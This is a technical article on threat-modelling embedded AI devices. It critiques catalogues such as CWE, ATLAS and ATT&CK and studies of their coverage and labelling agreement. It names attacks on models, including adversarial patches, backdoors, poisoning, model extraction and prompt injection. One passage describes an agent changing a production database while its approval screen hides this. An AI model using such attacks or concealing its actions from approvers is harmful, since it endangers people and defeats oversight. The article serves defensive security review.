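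Encrypted storage (four weeks) and protection against side channels (ten) do not fit the budget. Both mainly protect the maker's investment in the model. They do little to protect a person on the tracks, because an attacker who cannot steal the model can train an imitation instead. If competitors started copying the detector, the maker could reasonably decide to include them. Until then, someone with the authority to accept the risk should sign for both rows and set a date to review them.

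### Signs of a bad table

A reviewer can quickly tell from the CWE column whether a team understood what it was doing. If it contains "power analysis" or "data poisoning", someone has listed attacks as weaknesses. A simple check is to cover the threat column and ask an engineer what to change in the product. The engineer could work out a repair from "the device installs models without checking a signature" but not from "model poisoning".

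If a team rates every threat in the table high, it has usually asked only how bad the worst outcome would be. At a level crossing the worst outcome is always a collision, so a forged update gets the same rating as a measurement of the chip's electromagnetic emissions. The ratings then don't help the team divide up the 20 weeks, and the time tends to go to whichever threat someone presented last. The team should rate the threats again by the access each attacker needs and what the attack achieves by itself.

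The most serious fault is a mitigation without a test. "Improve robustness" could describe six weeks of training that changed nothing, and nobody would notice until someone tried an adversarial patch. The maker of the crossing camera could instead require the camera and radar together to find the obstacle in all of 59 staged closures. Passing that test would only support a claim that they miss fewer than 5% of obstacles. To support the 1.4% from the calculation above, the team would need 213 closures without a miss. It should check whether the railway will make a crossing available for that long before promising the figure.

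## Testing how much the catalogues cover

A threat model can look complete just because every row has a catalogue number. A reviewer should check whether the catalogue has a fitting entry for each threat and whether a second analyst would have picked the same one.

The measure for the first question is coverage, the share of a device's threats for which a catalogue has a fitting entry. EMB3D had an entry for seven of the ten threats to the level-crossing camera, so its coverage was 70%. But it covered only two of the four threats that the team rated high, so the 70% figure alone is misleading.

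Coverage also depends heavily on how the list of threats was chosen. EMB3D would cover 100% of a list taken entirely from EMB3D and 0% of a list limited to threats it lacks. Published coverage studies have the same problem to a lesser degree, and none uses a list chosen specifically for embedded devices.

### Looking for attacks that ATLAS lacks

In *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) checked whether ATLAS had missed any real threats. They took 15 attack scenarios from ATLAS, 14 from well-known papers and 60 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. They found the 60 incidents by searching for "attack", then checked each report for tactics or techniques from ATLAS or ATT&CK. Thirteen reports contained some, and after merging similar reports, they had eight incidents that ATLAS did not list. The paper reports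 32 new scenarios, but the eight incidents and the 14 scenarios from papers add up to only 22.

Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*. Their search returned 254 incidents, of which 18 matched ATLAS or ATT&CK and 12 were distinct. They also had a language model extract 55 techniques from a random sample of 300 papers. Together with the 12 distinct incidents and 26 scenarios from ATLAS, these made a total of 93. They counted 26 scenarios as new to ATLAS, but 22 of those were already in the 2022 study, and the other four are prompt injections.

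Both studies show that ATLAS lacked case studies, but they can't show that it lacks techniques, because the researchers discarded every incident that matched no existing technique. Any report of an entirely new kind of attack would be among the 47 incidents discarded in 2022 or the 236 discarded in 2025. Because the search was so loose, most of those incidents were probably not attacks on a model, but the published counts are not enough to confirm this.

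The researchers also described all 26 new scenarios with techniques already in ATLAS or ATT&CK. This is mild evidence that the techniques are broad enough, at least for image classifiers and chatbots. Foundjem and colleagues nevertheless say that ATLAS doesn't cover the theft of models through commercial interfaces, although their own table lists it under the ATLAS technique "Extract ML Model". They used a version of ATLAS with 52 techniques, but it had 84 by the time the study came out in December 2025.

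A few of the incidents involve devices. In one, three small stickers at an intersection could make Tesla's Autopilot swerve into the wrong lane. In another, poachers got past a South African park's high-tech security and killed four rhinos. But none of the techniques assigned to the 12 incidents involves measuring power, inducing faults or reading a memory chip. The results are therefore somewhat relevant to attacks such as holding a patch up to a camera, but barely relevant to attacks through the hardware.

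### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored whole frameworks against a list of threats to multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents share tools, memory and tasks. To build the list, the researchers wrote a technical description of such systems in 86 chapters and had a generative model look for threats in each part. This produced about 1,700 candidates. One professional with an Nvidia certificate in agentic AI reviewed them, and the final list has 193 threats in nine categories.

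The paper scores 16 frameworks, including ATLAS, on every threat using a three-point scale, with an expected average of at least 2. The lowest-scoring categories were non-determinism, where agents behave unpredictably, which averaged 1.231, and data leakage, which averaged 1.340. The best framework, from OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance, reached 65.3% coverage overall, yet the paper also reports that no framework covers a majority of any single category.

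The scale may explain this apparent contradiction. The averages suggest that it runs from 1 to 3, so a framework that covered nothing would still get a third of the maximum score. An average of 1.96 is 65.3% of 3, but measured from the bottom of the scale it is only

(1.96 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 48%

On the same basis, the frameworks' average for non-determinism would be about 12%.

Another reason the scores are low is how the researchers chose the threats. They told the generative model to explain how each threat differed from those already documented for single AI systems, for instance in the list by Vassilev and colleagues for NIST. This was meant to exclude familiar attacks such as adversarial examples, so describing those attacks well does little to raise a catalogue's score. That is reasonable in a study of the threats that agents add, but it means the percentages don't measure how well a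 framework covers AI threats in general.

Little of this applies to a heart monitor or a crossing camera. In one typical threat, an approval screen shows "Update customer record" but not that an agent is changing a production database. A detector with fixed 8-bit weights gives the same result every time for the same input, so non-determinism hardly arises. One threat that does apply is that people who have to approve too many requests stop reading them. Railway staff who override the camera after every false stop could easily fall into the same habit.

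### A taxonomy made for AI

Pispa and Halunen reviewed six existing frameworks in *A Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Taxonomy*, a paper for a 2024 conference on cyber warfare, and found all of them inadequate for classifying AI vulnerabilities. They argue that AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, covers only flaws from a model's development, so it has no category for a sensor that degrades in use. Their main objection to ATLAS is that one vulnerability can enable several attacks and would then appear in several places.

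This is a reasoned opinion, since it is not based on a count of the threats each framework covers. Only AVID was meant to classify AI vulnerabilities. ATLAS lists attacks, so its poor coverage of vulnerabilities is unsurprising.

Their own taxonomy asks three questions about a vulnerability. Which phase does it affect: development, training or deployment? Which of seven qualities, such as accuracy, privacy or safety, does it compromise? And how far does it push the system from its intended behaviour, on a seven-step scale from "performs correctly" to actions that an attacker directs outside the system's normal bounds? They tried it on two published attacks, both close to embedded devices:

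| Attack | Phase | Qualities compromised | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious circuit in an FPGA that runs an image classifier | Development | Accuracy, fairness, reliability, robustness | 1 or 2 |
| Altered traffic signs that a self-driving car misreads | Deployment | Accuracy, safety | 3, or 4 in some cases |

The levels in this table are hard to interpret because Pispa and Halunen number them inconsistently. They write that the scale starts at zero, but their list runs from 1 to 7. They rate a disabled collision-avoidance system as level 3, which matches number 3 in the list, where the AI does nothing. For the traffic signs, they use level 3 to mean wrong actions that the attacker does not direct, which is number 4 in the list. Two analysts who both followed the paper could therefore assign different levels to the same attack.

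The labels also give little guidance on repairs. On the crossing camera, an unsigned model update and a printed patch could both be labelled "deployment; accuracy and safety; directed actions within the system's bounds", although the first calls for a signature check and the second for another sensor. The taxonomy would help someone compare consequences across products, but an engineer choosing a repair would still need CWE or something like it.

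### Would two analysts pick the same entry?

A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two people agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Foundjem and colleagues had two security professionals double-check the labels on their vulnerabilities and report a kappa of 0.93, which is very high.

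But those labels had few possible values. One, for instance, showed which of three software layers a vulnerability was in. If the three layers were equally common, a kappa of 0.93 would mean agreement in about 95% of cases. Choosing among dozens of ATLAS techniques is harder, and a person checking an existing label is also more likely to accept it than to come up with it independently.

The two studies of ATLAS contain signs of how hard it is to classify incidents consistently. Tidjon and Khomh filed the theft of $50 million from The DAO, an automated investment fund, under "Cost Harvesting" and "Denial of Service". The later study files what appears to be the same theft under "Evade ML Model" and "Denial of Service", although the fund had no learned model to evade. The 2022 paper also includes a military drone's attack on soldiers in Libya, which starts with Reconnaissance in one table and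 Resource Development in another. Analysts who had never worked together would probably differ more.

In *SMSI*, Radaideh and Khreis (2026) tested how well a program can make such choices. SMSI reads an architecture model of a cyber-physical system, looks up CVE records for each component, assigns ATT&CK techniques to the records and recommends security controls. To test the assignment of techniques, they used 419 CVE records of exploited vulnerabilities, which experts had matched to techniques in 806 pairs. A language model, Gemma-4 26B, read each record's description and a list of 214 techniques, then named up to five.

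| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| The model's first choice was one of the experts' techniques | 51.8% of records |
| At least one of its five choices was | 78.3% of records |
| Share of all the experts' techniques among its choices | 35.4% |

The last two figures are inconsistent if both refer to the same 806 pairs. If 78.3% of the 419 records have at least one correct choice, there are at least 328 correct choices, or 41% of 806. The two measures probably count matches differently. Either way, a list that contains one correct technique may well lack others, so an analyst can use it for suggestions but not as a finished mapping.

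With hints from the chain linking CWE through CAPEC to ATT&CK, the share of records with at least one correct choice fell from 78.3% to 73.3%.

Radaideh and Khreis also trained a classifier on about 191,000 pairs. They measured it by F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of its answers that are right) and recall *R* (the share of right answers that it finds):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The classifier's F1 was 0.757 over all answers together, with a precision of 0.770 and a recall of 0.744. The average of the F1 scores for each of 105 techniques was only 0.383, and at least ten techniques scored zero because the training data had too few examples of them. Techniques against hardware are rare in such data, so the higher figure is a poor guide to how well the classifier would do for an embedded device. Many of the training labels also came from the CWE–CAPEC chain rather than from experts,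 so the classifier may partly have learned to reproduce the chain.

The example system is an invented hospital gateway that connects bedside instruments to a cloud service. Its nine components are ordinary software such as Ubuntu, OpenSSL and PostgreSQL, with 199 CVE records among them, so it is less like an embedded AI device than it sounds. SMSI uses only ATT&CK's Enterprise matrix. It also needs a CVE record to start from, so it would miss the four threats to the crossing camera for which no record can be expected, including the patch and the backdoor.

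The study compares a program with experts but doesn't measure how often experts agree with one another. The program's 51.8% would be almost as good as a person if two experts made the same first choice only 55% of the time, but poor if they agreed 95% of the time. A maker that wants to know how reliable its own mappings are has to measure that agreement itself.

### Extending the catalogues or building separate ones

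To close the gaps, MITRE and the CVE Program could extend the general catalogues, or someone could build separate AI taxonomies and link them to the general ones.

The best argument for extending the existing catalogues is that AI systems are software systems, as Jonathan Spring says in the title of his talk. Foundjem and colleagues searched discussions of popular machine-learning projects on GitHub for CVE numbers and found 834 valid ones. Denial of service was the most common type of flaw. TensorFlow was the dependency with the most occurrences (184), followed by the Linux kernel (45), and an embedded AI device may well contain both. Security teams, scanning tools and suppliers' bulletins already use CWE and CVE numbers, so a new entry in those catalogues reaches people who would never open an AI taxonomy. The gaps also look small. CWE had an entry for nine of the ten threats to the crossing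 camera, and rewording two of its AI entries would let them cover classifiers.

The GitHub search looked for CVE numbers, so it could only find flaws that already had one. Maugeri's count of CVE records has the same limit. Both show that AI products contain many ordinary flaws, which hardly anyone disputes, but they don't show that ordinary flaws make up most of the problem.

The best argument for a separate taxonomy is that the general catalogues have no place for some important facts about learned models. For a printed patch, a maker needs to know how often it works, against which weights and under what conditions. A CWE entry describes a type of mistake and has no place for a success rate. A separate catalogue can also include laboratory attacks that ATT&CK would leave out, and it can change quickly. ATLAS had only 30 techniques when Tidjon and Khomh studied it in 2022. There is more reason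 for CWE to change slowly, since many tools depend on it and MITRE admits that attacks on AI are still hard to distinguish from weaknesses.

Programs could do part of the linking. Radaideh and Khreis tested models on the last step, which links ATT&CK techniques to security controls. The best model had a correct control among its first ten suggestions for 79.8% of 94 techniques. They think this step worked well because both kinds of description use formal security language, whereas CVE descriptions are full of product jargon. But links go out of date, as ATLAS's link to Defense Evasion did when MITRE split that tactic. Every new taxonomy adds links to maintain, and Nguyen and colleagues already had 16 frameworks to compare.

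For embedded devices, extending the existing catalogues seems the better choice for weaknesses and vulnerabilities, because the maker has one product to repair and the repair is often outside the model, in a signature check or a second sensor. For attacker behaviour, it makes sense to keep ATLAS separate and link its techniques to CWE, because much of the work against a model takes place on the attacker's own computer, and ATLAS has a tactic for that. Success rates belong in the maker's test report, whichever catalogue holds the entry. This is a practical judgement, since none of these studies tried both approaches on the same threats.

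### A check for reviewers

A reviewer can test a finished threat model in an afternoon:

1. **Look for threats without an entry.** Each should keep its row, with "no fitting entry", the nearest candidate and what that candidate leaves out. If the table has no such rows, ask whether the team wrote down any threats before it opened the catalogues. Mark each entry as fitting, fitting partly or missing, and count the threats rated high separately.
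2. **Check the versions and the numbers.** Make sure that each catalogue has a version and a date, then look up a few of the numbers. Foundjem and colleagues give "EXF-T1041" as ATLAS's number for model extraction, but ATLAS's numbers begin with "AML", and T1041 in ATT&CK is a way of sending stolen data out of a network.
3. **Have two people map a sample.** Give them the same 20 threats without the catalogue columns, and don't let them confer. Include some threats that act through the model and some that act through the chip.

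Some disagreements are harmless because both labels lead to the same repair, as when one person writes CWE-121 for a buffer overflow and the other writes the broader CWE-787. But if one writes CWE-1039 for a backdoored model and the other writes CWE-1357, the remedies differ, and the team has to agree on what the flaw is before it spends any money.

With 20 threats, the result is only a rough estimate. If the two people agree on 15, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between 51% and 91%. The five disagreements are more useful than the percentage because each one identifies a row the team should rewrite.
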